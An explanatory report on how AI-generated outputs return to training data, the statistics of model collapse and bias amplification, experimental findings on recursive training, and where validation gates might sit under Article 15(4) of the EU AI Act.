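# AI outputs that re-enter training data, and validation gates under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

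## How AI outputs return to training data

Developers train AI systems on large collections of examples, and a growing number of those examples come from earlier AI systems. Text, images, labels and decisions that one model produced can end up in the training data for the next, by design or because nobody noticed. As a result, models can lose information about rare cases, and biases in their outputs can grow stronger. Article 15(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses part of this problem for certain systems that keep learning after release.

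OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes many answers and an automatic score rewards some of them. One score, meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The model therefore wrote such answers more often, even for users who had never chosen the personality. OpenAI also reused model-written answers in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it receives. A search of the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI gives no figure for how much of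 the rise came from the reused answers and how much from the reward itself.

### Training sets, distributions and tails

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a set of examples, called the training set. For a language model, the examples are passages of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. For a credit-scoring system, they might be past loan applications, each with a label recording whether the borrower repaid.

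A model mostly learns from its training examples which things occur, how often, and together with what. Statisticians call this pattern a distribution. In a set of loan applications, salaried employees with steady incomes may make up most of the distribution, while a beekeeper who earns everything between May and August is a rare case in one of its tails. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a generative model, which produces new text or images, as an approximation of the unknown distribution behind its training set. Samples from the model therefore reflect the errors in that approximation.

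Synthetic data is data that a model produced rather than data recorded from people or the world, whether or not anyone has labelled it synthetic. Recursive training means training each generation of a model partly or wholly on the output of earlier generations.

### Four routes back into the data

Developers of large language models start with text that automated programs called crawlers collect from public web pages. People post AI-written text on those pages, usually without a label, and the crawlers collect it too. In December 2023, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, got replies telling them to write to OpenAI's support address, the Daily Dot reported. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied on 9 December, in a post that Wccftech reproduced, that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had picked some up by accident. He was answering the charge that xAI had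 copied its rival, so he had an interest in this explanation, though it is plausible. When AI text returns this way, the people who publish the pages control the data. The developer decides only what to collect and keep, and usually cannot tell which pages a model wrote.

Developers also make synthetic data on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), from Hugging Face and the University of Sheffield, calls it "a standard component" in training large language models and presents an open dataset of 486 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of rephrased web text. *It's All Training* (2026) trains small models on a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, all generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Developers can closely control what such data contains. The designers of that corpus, for instance, decided that 20% of its questions should lead to a refusal,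 a correction or a hedge, because a model that sees only confident answers learns to always answer confidently.

The developer knows the origin of purpose-made data, but outsiders often do not, because the leading laboratories keep their synthetic datasets private. Even the developer may know only the most recent step. A developer who has a model rephrase a web page knows which model rephrased it, but may not know whether a person or another model wrote the page. The goblins also spread through purpose-made data. OpenAI knew exactly where its fine-tuning examples came from but had not noticed what was in them.

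A deployed system's decisions can also shape its future training data. For example, if an employer uses a program to rank applicants, recruiters interview those near the top, and the provider later retrains the program on the record of who got hired, the ranking has influenced the new training labels. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to the Act, also uses a hiring assistant to illustrate the risk. The organisation that runs the system, or its provider, controls this data and can know its origin if the logs record what the program recommended and what a person decided. But the logs lack information on how rejected applicants would have done in the job, because nobody finds out.

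Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, built this imbalance into a simulation of credit screening. Analysts review every case the system flags but only 5% of the cases it clears. They therefore find wrong flags but miss most wrong clearances, so anyone who adjusts the system to reduce its visible errors will tend to make it flag less. The 5% is an assumption of the simulation, though many real screening operations must face a similar imbalance.

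The newest way for outputs to return to training data is through AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a browser or a database. Agents produce detailed logs, and some keep a memory of earlier tasks. Developers can use either as examples for further tuning, and as *It's All Training* notes, agent traces (records of the steps an agent took) are already part of the synthetic text on which developers train. The agent's operator usually holds the logs and knows which agent wrote each file. But a single file may mix the user's words, text from web pages, database results and the model's own guesses, and a saved guess can later look like a fact.

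An agent's memory can change its behaviour even if nobody retrains the underlying model. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret "adaptiveness after deployment", a phrase in the Act's definition of an AI system, as covering the accumulation of memory. Even on that reading, an agent with a memory does not necessarily "continue to learn" in the sense of Article 15(4).

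### How much of the web AI has written

Of the four routes, only the open web can readily be measured from outside. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), published in August 2026 by the US-based Pew Research Center, examined English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers take training text. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages in its July 2026 sample. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the share was over a third. In samples from 2026, about one in ten .com pages showed such signs, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

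The team drew 490,000 pages at random, 10,000 from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran each page's text through Open Pangram, a detection model that scores text from 0 to 1 based on statistical differences between human and AI writing. They counted any page that scored at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship or editing.

The figure for recent pages is the less reliable of the two. The Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that a program can read, and that those pages are not a random subset of the web. The detector also makes mistakes in both directions. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably written by people. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector and got the same verdict in 96% of cases, but some of that agreement is due to chance because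 both tools classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both detectors also come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

A larger study published in October 2026 puts the share much higher. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and combined two detectors with a statistical model of their errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, their estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure for almost the same month.

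Missed pages explain only a little of that gap. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram detects 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. If it did equally well on Pew's sample and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, the true share there would be about 13%. The teams also made different choices about what to count. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and weighted their sample to match the archive. At their setting, the detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew. This suggests a more lenient cut-off, which the statistical model then had to correct for. The safest estimate seems to be that between a tenth and a third of English pages in the archive contain AI text, and that the share is rising.

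Estimates for new material are higher still, because they exclude old pages, which can't contain AI text. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate that 35% of newly published websites are AI-generated or AI-assisted. The firm Graphite looked only at articles and listicles and found that AI had primarily written about half of new ones since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

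None of these numbers is the share of AI text in any model's training set, because developers filter the archive heavily before they train on it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied how this filtering affects an extreme kind of machine text, the nonsense pages that website owners generate to trap AI crawlers. In a reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used public training corpus, 3.0% of the archived trap pages survived. A scan of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found one such page, which the corpus's language filter had rated as English with a confidence of 0.985. The filters remove most of this material, but they test the surface of a text, so fluent AI prose presumably passes much more easily.

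### Lost information and amplified bias

The most studied harm is loss of information. Xie and Hu write that when a model trains on its own output, common patterns become overrepresented, rare ones fade and the outputs grow more alike. Each round of training then starts from data in which rare patterns are slightly rarer than before. Researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse, though they define it in different ways. Since the first experiments in 2023, they have looked for it mainly in models that generate text and images. Unlike data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a training set, model collapse needs no attacker.

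Amplified bias works differently. A system treats a group of people worse than it should, its outputs enter the training data, and the next version learns from them that this treatment was correct. A program that only answers yes or no can amplify bias this way, and one that also explains its answers can do so while its explanations stay varied and fluent. The two harms overlap when the rare cases are people. If a lender's model loses information about beekeepers, for example, it will probably also start to misjudge them.

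The duty on feedback loops in Article 15(4) is aimed at bias and applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems are those in certain sensitive categories, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 15*, describes feedback loops as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". Engineers use the term more broadly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a feedback loop as any cycle in which a model's outputs influence the distribution of its data, a definition that does not mention bias. Most experiments on model collapse therefore concern a harm that Article 15(4) does not name, in models to which it often does not apply. For example, training a general chatbot on web pages does not by itself bring a company under Article 15(4).

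### Where a validation gate can stand

Interrupting any of these loops requires a check somewhere along it. A validation gate is a check with a stated pass rule that an output, a dataset or a retrained system must meet before it moves to the next step. The Act does not use the term or prescribe such a gate. It does use the term "validation data", but this means data for evaluating and tuning a model during development.

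One possible gate is at a record's origin. It checks provenance, the recorded information about where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, and might admit only records that a named person wrote or confirmed. This suits a company's own decision logs, where the facts are available if someone stored them. It works badly on web text, because a developer can mostly only guess where the text came from. A looser rule that required only a known source would have admitted the answers containing goblins, since they came from OpenAI's own models.

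A gate can instead test a record's content. A verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, judges whether the record is good enough to train on, regardless of its source. OpenAI used a crude gate of this kind when it filtered training data that contained creature words. The company's own audit shows why this is difficult, since most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A verifier that checks records one at a time may also miss a pattern that is a problem only when it is frequent. OpenAI notes, for example, that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless.

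The remaining place for a gate is after retraining, where the new version has to pass tests before it replaces the old one. Akhtyamov's simulation has such a gate, although it tests changes to the instructions and checks around a fixed model, not to the model's parameters. The gate admits a new version only if it clearly reduces the kind of error that prompted the change and gets wrong at most 0.5% of the cases that the old version got right. It admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases that Akhtyamov had held back for checking. Without the gate, when a change only had to reduce visible errors, 309 harmful changes were admitted. The simulation used artificial data and no language model, so the result supports the gate's logic more than its performance in a real bank.

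Tests on a finished system also catch only what somebody thought to measure. The model's habit of mentioning goblins did not show up as a drop in OpenAI's evaluation scores. Instead, users complained that the model had become oddly familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to add the word to the list they were checking.

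## Why repeated training on model output loses information

Recursive training loses information even when nobody makes a mistake, because a training set is a finite sample and almost never reproduces the distribution behind it exactly. A model trained only on its predecessor's output lacks the information that earlier samples left out, and its own training sample leaves out more.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature, is the best-known account of this process. It distinguishes early model collapse, in which a model starts to lose the tails of the original distribution, from late model collapse, in which the model settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much lower variance, a measure of how widely the data spread around their average. Shumailov and colleagues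 attribute both stages to three kinds of error that build up over the generations.

### Three sources of error

The main cause of this loss is statistical approximation error, which comes from finite samples. Whenever a developer draws a limited number of records from a model, the sample may omit some of the outputs the model can produce. This error disappears only as the sample size goes to infinity.

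Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data. Suppose the monthly incomes of loan applicants cluster around €2,000 and €6,000. A model that can only fit a single bell curve will centre it near €4,000 and generate many applicants with an income that hardly anyone has. More data would not help. But if this were the only error, it would distort the data only once, because the next model could fit its predecessor's bell curve exactly.

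Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the usual training algorithm may favour some solutions over others, or the developer may have chosen a poor objective for it to optimise. The three errors also interact. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a more flexible model may offset the noise in a sample, but may also learn it and pass it on.

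Most of the theory focuses on finite samples because they are enough to cause collapse without the other two errors. Much of it also assumes that new model output replaces the earlier training data in each generation. Shumailov and colleagues describe a general mixture of original data, the previous generation's data and new model output, but their proofs assume that the training set is entirely new output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a wrong symbol in the article's original statement of this assumption.

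### How a rare case disappears

Suppose that one loan applicant in 1,000 is a beekeeper and that a developer draws 1,000 applications at random. Each application has a 0.999 probability of coming from somebody else, so the probability that the sample contains no beekeepers is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A model that exactly copies the frequencies in a sample with no beekeepers will give them a probability of zero. It will never generate a beekeeper's application, so if each model's output replaces the previous training data, no later model will be trained on one.

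If the first sample contains a beekeeper, the next sample carries the same risk. If the first happens to contain two, the model generates beekeepers at a rate of two in 1,000, and the next sample might contain three, or none. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole process, the share of beekeepers stays at one in 1,000, but in any single run it moves up and down at random until it reaches zero, where it stays. The probability that the beekeepers have disappeared is about 53% after the second sample and 84% after the tenth.

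Shumailov and colleagues show that, with a fixed sample size, every category except one eventually disappears, and that the chance of a given category remaining equals its share in the original data. Beekeepers therefore disappear with a probability of 99.9%. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the model ends up generating only beekeepers. Larger samples only delay this. A first sample of 10,000 applications would almost certainly include some beekeepers, but their share would still change at random, in smaller steps.

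Real models do not copy frequencies this exactly. They generalise, so a model trained without any beekeeper's application may still give one a small probability. The rule that a lost case cannot return therefore holds strictly only for the exact copier. However, Xie and Hu note that the way developers generate data can make rare cases even rarer. For example, a low "temperature" setting makes a model produce its likelier options more often. In a choice between two options, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which turns a one-in-1,000 option into a one-in-a-million option.

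### How the variance shrinks

For quantities such as income, the loss shows up in the variance. Suppose that the data follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Each generation draws n values, estimates the mean and variance from them, and generates the next n values from the fitted curve. A common method of estimation is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For a normal distribution, it gives the sample mean x̄ and the average squared distance of the values from that mean:

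σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This estimate is slightly too small on average, because x̄ is at the center of the sample, while the true mean μ may lie to one side. The sample's average squared distance from μ equals σ̂² plus (x̄ − μ)². That average has expected value σ², and (x̄ − μ)² has expected value σ²/n, so σ̂² has expected value (1 − 1/n)σ².

The next generation starts from this smaller variance and, on average, shrinks it again by the same factor. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%. With n = 1,000, it is still about 90%.

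Meanwhile the centre of the curve drifts, because each new sample mean differs from the last by a random amount. The expected square of the total drift equals the variance the curve has lost. After 100 generations with n = 100, this is about 63% of the original variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the shortfall. The estimate is then unbiased and the expected variance stays at σ² in every generation, but the model still collapses. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and factors that average one do not cancel out when multiplied. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10%, for instance, leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the starting value. Over many generations the variance therefore shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average at σ². With n = 100, the median variance after 100 generations is about 36% of the original with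 the unbiased estimate, and about 13% with maximum likelihood, which also has the systematic shrinkage.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a normal distribution with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability one, and the expected squared distance from the original data grows without limit. This holds even if the original data are not normal.

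*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses a dispute over whether the drifting mean or the shrinking variance does more damage, and finds that they contribute equally to the total loss of information. A calculation for one generation gives the same split. Each estimated parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, and a normal distribution has two parameters, the mean and the variance. If the developer knew the true variance, only the mean would need estimating and information would be lost half as fast.

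The drift is fairly easy to notice because the average output moves. The shrinking variance can proceed without an obvious shift, which is why the paper calls it a "silent killer". The paper also proves that no other estimation method can fundamentally beat this rate of loss, so a better formula cannot fix pure replacement, and the loop needs some input from outside.

### What retained real data changes

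Developers usually keep their original data. Old web pages stay in archives, and banks keep old loan files. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares training in which model output replaces the original data with training in which it is added to that data. The paper uses linear regression, a model simple enough to solve exactly.

In this set-up, each record has d input variables and a label, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T real records. It then produces new labels for the same inputs, again with noise, and the second model learns from those. The first model's expected squared prediction error, excluding the unavoidable noise, is σ²d/(T − d − 1).

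Under replacement, the second model recovers the first model's weights plus a new random error, and each later model adds another. These errors are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up. After n generations, the expected squared error is n times that of the first model. Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and Julia Kempe had already proved this result.

Under accumulation, the nth model trains on n batches of labels. Because every batch has the same inputs, fitting all of them together gives the average of the separate fits. For the first n − 1 batches, that average is the previous model. The newest batch alone would give the previous model plus a new error eₙ. That batch is 1/n of the data, so the new model equals the previous one plus eₙ/n. The nth generation therefore adds 1/n² of the first generation's squared error. The total squared error is the first generation's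 multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations are trained.

Part of this advantage might come from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a training set that grows just as fast but contains only output from the latest model. Averaging over n fresh batches reduces the squared error added at that step to 1/n of the original, so the total error is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the expected error in each case as a multiple of the first model's.

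| Generation | Replacement, fixed size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| In the long run | no limit | no limit | 1.64 |

The proof of the π²/6 bound assumes that the true relationship is linear, the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the noise is independent from one generation to the next. It also assumes that the inputs are the same each time and that each batch has at least two more records than input variables. Other models need their own conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* studies maximum likelihood more generally, with synthetic data gradually added to the original set. According to Zhang and Chen's (2026) summary of this work in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

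Whether the bound rules out collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error grows without limit. By this definition, a model with 64% more error than the first has not collapsed, although a developer who had stopped after the first generation would have a better model. In this set-up, accumulated model output does limited harm but brings no benefit. A model's average error can also stay bounded while it gets worse on rare cases, and a linear regression with well-behaved inputs has few rare cases where this could happen.

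### Fixed budgets and fixed shares of real data

When data accumulate, the training set grows with every generation and eventually becomes too large for a developer to train on in full. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) therefore added an intermediate case in which all data stay in the pool but each generation trains on a subset of fixed size. If every generation adds as many records as the original set contained, a random subset of 1,000 records at generation 100 will include only about ten real ones. They saw slow degradation with normal distributions, with another method of estimating distributions, and with fine-tuned language models. Losses stayed stable when they trained on the whole pool, even though its share of real data also fell towards zero.

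Of the three cases, the fixed budget seems closest to what happens with web data, because old pages remain available but developers train on a filtered selection. However, developers can choose how to make that selection, and they do not have to sample real and synthetic records in proportion to how many of each exist.

One way to limit the loss is to reserve a fixed share of each training set for real data. Suppose a model estimates a single average, a share α of its training records is new real data, and its predecessor generates the rest. A fraction 1 − α of the predecessor's error then carries over, and the new sample adds its own. The expected squared error settles at 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that of a single round, which is about 1.3 times if half the data are real, 5 times at 10% and 50 times at 1%. In this simple case, any positive share of real data prevents the error from growing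 without limit.

More complicated models may need a minimum share of real data, because training can magnify inherited errors. If each round of training enlarged an inherited error by 25%, the share of real data would have to exceed 20% for the error to shrink. Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved a similar stability condition in 2024. According to Xie and Hu, it requires a sufficiently high proportion of real data. Zhang and Chen add that the first model must approximate the real data well before the loop starts. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, include the model's architecture as a factor to explain why some experiments ended in collapse and others did not.

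*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that starting with plenty of real data and gradually phasing it out always fails in the long run. For normal distributions, keeping the share of real data constant also works better than any declining share that uses the same total amount of real data.

That seems to contradict the results on accumulation, where the share of real data also declines. The difference is probably in the synthetic data. Under accumulation, it includes output from the earliest models, which were still close to the truth, whereas in a mixing schedule the latest model presumably supplies all of it.

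Simply pooling real and synthetic records may also be wasteful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) analyses loops that receive fresh real data in each round and finds that weighting the two kinds of data differently works substantially better than treating them alike. To do this, a developer has to know which records are real. Theoretical work on "strong" collapse suggests a more serious problem with mixing. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) find that one synthetic record in 1,000 can be enough to stop larger training sets from improving a model.

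### Larger samples instead of real data

Even without new real data, a developer can slow the loss of information by producing more records with each generation of the model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes recursive training as a random walk. The model's parameters start near their true values, and each generation moves them by a random step. Larger samples make the steps smaller. If the sample size stays fixed, the steps do not shrink, and the parameters eventually drift far from their true values.

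The expected squared length of a step is proportional to 1/n, where n is now the number of records in that generation. The walk stays near its starting point only if these terms have a finite sum. If n grows in direct proportion to the number of generations, the sum is infinite, so the third column of the table has no limit. As *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) restates the condition, the sample must grow faster than that, even if only slightly, when the estimates are unbiased. Biased estimates require still faster growth because their errors push the walk in one direction.

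In the regression example, a purely synthetic training set would achieve the same π²/6 bound as accumulation if its size grew with the square of the generation number. At generation 100, it would have to be 10,000 times the size of the original, whereas accumulation needs only 100 times the original size and one new batch per generation. Han and colleagues regard such growth as impractical over many generations and propose a trained filter instead. The filter has to learn from examples that a person or another program has labelled as good. Neither enlarging the training set nor filtering it can restore information that was already missing from the first real sample.

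### Whether one real record is enough

According to a May 2026 press release from King's College London, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, researchers found that as little as one data point from the outside world prevented model collapse "in all cases". Their paper, *Lost in retraining: Closed-loop learning and model collapse in exponential families*, by Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi, appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2026. Foffano's *Lost in Retraining*, an article from Marsili's institute in Trieste, gives the full citation.

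*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a preprint, is more careful than the press release. It concerns exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal distribution and the coin toss. Fitting one of these by maximum likelihood requires only a few averages of the data. The fitted model has the same averages as its training sample, so the next sample will also have them in expectation, though random noise will shift the actual values. A quantity that behaves like this is called a martingale, and the share of beekeepers was one example. If such an average can only move within a limited range, it eventually gets stuck at a value where all generated records agree and further sampling changes nothing.

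Jangjoo and colleagues then add m records from an outside source to the M records that the model generates in each round. These outside records pull the parameters back slightly each round. As M grows, the pull and the random noise both weaken, and the balance between them stays the same. In the long run, the probability of finding the model at given parameter values is proportional to exp(−2mD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the outside source. Because this formula does not depend on M, a single outside record per round can keep the model from getting stuck, even among a huge number of generated ones.

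"One data point" here means one in every round, which is enough to keep a model from getting stuck but not enough to make it accurate. If a yes-or-no feature is true of half the population and the model gets one outside record per round, the formula makes its long-run estimate of that share equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The model is then useless even though it has not collapsed. With 50 outside records per round, the estimate would typically be within about five percentage points of the truth. Rare cases are more easily lost. With one outside record per round, a beekeeper will appear only once in 1,000 rounds on average, and by the earlier arithmetic will probably vanish again within a few generations.

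According to the preprint, the benefit of outside data "depends on the details of the model". It also examines regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, and prior assumptions about the parameters' values. These can prevent collapse without outside data, but they did not in one of its examples, where a model of counts still sank to zero. When they work, they pull the model towards the developer's assumptions, which may introduce a different distortion.

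Other results support the basic idea. Borkar (2025), in *A Theoretical Basis for Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also finds that the long-run behaviour changes if an outside source contributes samples, "howsoever minor" its contribution. King's College London reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. But Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks usually have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and work in a very different regime. Developers of such models therefore cannot conclude from this result that a token amount of real data is safe.

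### Real inputs with reused labels

Information can also be lost when every input is real, as in the regression example, where only the labels came from models. This arrangement is common because correct labels are often harder to get than new inputs. A lender, for example, has plenty of new applications but may have to wait years to learn who repaid.

Zhang and Chen study such a loop when there are fewer records than input variables, and describe a failure they call screening collapse. In each generation, the current model labels a fresh batch of real inputs, and the next model is trained on those labels alone. With too few records, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the procedure produces the set with the smallest overall magnitude. Those weights capture only the part of the true relationship present in the batch.

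If the inputs are uncorrelated, r records with p variables preserve a fraction r/p of the signal on average, and (r/p)ᵍ remains after g generations. With 500 applications and 1,000 variables, the signal halves with each generation, and less than 0.1% remains after ten. The applications themselves are still real, so a provenance record that covers only the inputs would not show this loss.

The damage is hard to undo if the developer also uses the labels to decide which variables to keep. When there are thousands of candidates, developers commonly rank them by how closely each is related to the label and fit the final model only on the best. As the signal fades, random noise increasingly determines the ranking. In the limit, with uncorrelated inputs and no noise in the labelling model, the selection is random. If three of 1,000 variables matter and the developer keeps 100, the probability of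 keeping all three is then about 0.1%. The final model cannot learn from discarded variables, even if the developer trains it on correct labels.

An irrelevant variable may rank above a relevant one because it is correlated with several others that matter. The ranking is then wrong even on average, and a larger sample makes the wrong ranking more likely.

Zhang and Chen consider two remedies. The first is to use real labels for a fixed share of the records. If half the labels are real, the average gap between relevant and irrelevant variables eventually settles at half its original size instead of vanishing. With a fixed number of records, however, noise may still hide the gap. The second remedy is accumulation, which reduces the noise by adding records, but the signal then settles at what the first batch of real labels contained. If that batch ranked the variables wrongly, later generations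 reproduce the wrong ranking with growing confidence.

They also tested both remedies on a gene-expression dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 variables, using three ranking methods and 100 splits into training and test data. Both generally worked better than replacement. When the final model also had to learn from the reused labels, accumulation gave the lowest prediction error with all three ranking methods. It was less reliable at preserving the original choice of variables when they were ranked by mutual information, a measure that also picks up nonlinear relationships. Because the dataset is small and the model that produced the labels was deliberately simple, these results are weak evidence of how fast a large neural network would lose information in the same way.

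## What experiments on recursive training have found

In experiments, models reliably get worse when each generation trains only on the output of the one before. When model output is added to the original data, average error usually remains stable, although rare details can still disappear. Most of these experiments used models much smaller than today's commercial ones.

Experiments on text mostly measure how well a model predicts passages held out of its training data. One common score is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Another is perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. A model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better. Because both scores average over all tokens, a model can get worse at predicting many rare cases with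 little effect on either score.

### Language models without their original data

In a 2024 Nature article, Shumailov and colleagues experimented with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters that Meta had pretrained on a large text collection. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then cut the original training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on the generated text. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

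The models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity on the real test set when the later training sets contained no original text. In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. Shumailov and colleagues plotted these runs on a perplexity axis from 32 to 42, and the runs without real data on one from 35 to 60. The models in the second version were also trained for ten passes over their data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

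Later models wrote more of the sequences to which the first model gave a high probability, as one would expect if the tails of the distribution were shrinking. But they also wrote some sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to test whether this kind of repetition caused the collapse. The models did worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

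The researchers generated the text with beam search, which tracks several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Like a low temperature, this favours common phrases, so it probably removed the tails of the distribution faster than ordinary sampling would have. But they only fine-tuned models that had already learned from real text, which should have limited how far each generation drifted.

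### Quality and diversity in image generators

Sina Alemohammad and colleagues studied similar loops with images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023). One experiment trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on FFHQ, a dataset of faces. As synthetic images accumulated in the training data, the Fréchet Inception Distance doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, according to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). This distance measures how much generated images differ from real ones in the average and variation of their features. A higher value can mean that the images look less realistic, are too similar to one another, or both, so the doubling shows that the generator got worse but not in which of these ways.

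Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of variational autoencoders, which learn to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them, on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. When each model's output replaced the earlier data, quality and diversity both fell until the model generated essentially a single face.

When the output accumulated instead, the faces kept most of their quality but became less varied. They still differed in major traits such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories. Its test error also rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. Accumulation therefore did not fully preserve the tails of the distribution in this experiment. Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, using a different type of image model and a much smaller dataset, saw rapid degradation even with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues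 mention this result but leave explaining the difference to later research.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no such decline in language models when generated data was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They trained four small models from scratch, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. When the new data replaced the old, cross-entropy on the test set rose for every model size and at both sampling temperatures, 0.3 and 1.0, and it rose faster at the lower temperature. When the data accumulated, cross-entropy stayed the same or fell.

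By the eighth generation under replacement, the 125-million-parameter model was writing stories that contained non-words such as "possibilitant". When the researchers enlarged the purely synthetic dataset to match the size of the accumulated one, the models still degraded, but more slowly, as the theory for linear regression predicts.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the original data in this experiment were synthetic too, and "real" only in the sense that they existed before the recursive training began. They were also simple and uniform, with fewer rare cases to lose than web data.

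The team also tested a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight generations, the model's error stayed roughly constant with accumulation. With replacement, most of the increase in error came in the first generation trained on synthetic data, and little changed after that. The steady increase predicted for linear regression therefore does not occur in every model.

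Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison in the three settings that the Nature article had used to demonstrate collapse. For language models, they fine-tuned Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, Nvidia's instruction-following dataset. Replacement again led to collapse, and accumulation avoided it. For normal distributions, they derived a formula for the share of the expected variance that remains if accumulation continues forever. It gives about 84% with ten records per generation and 98% with 100.

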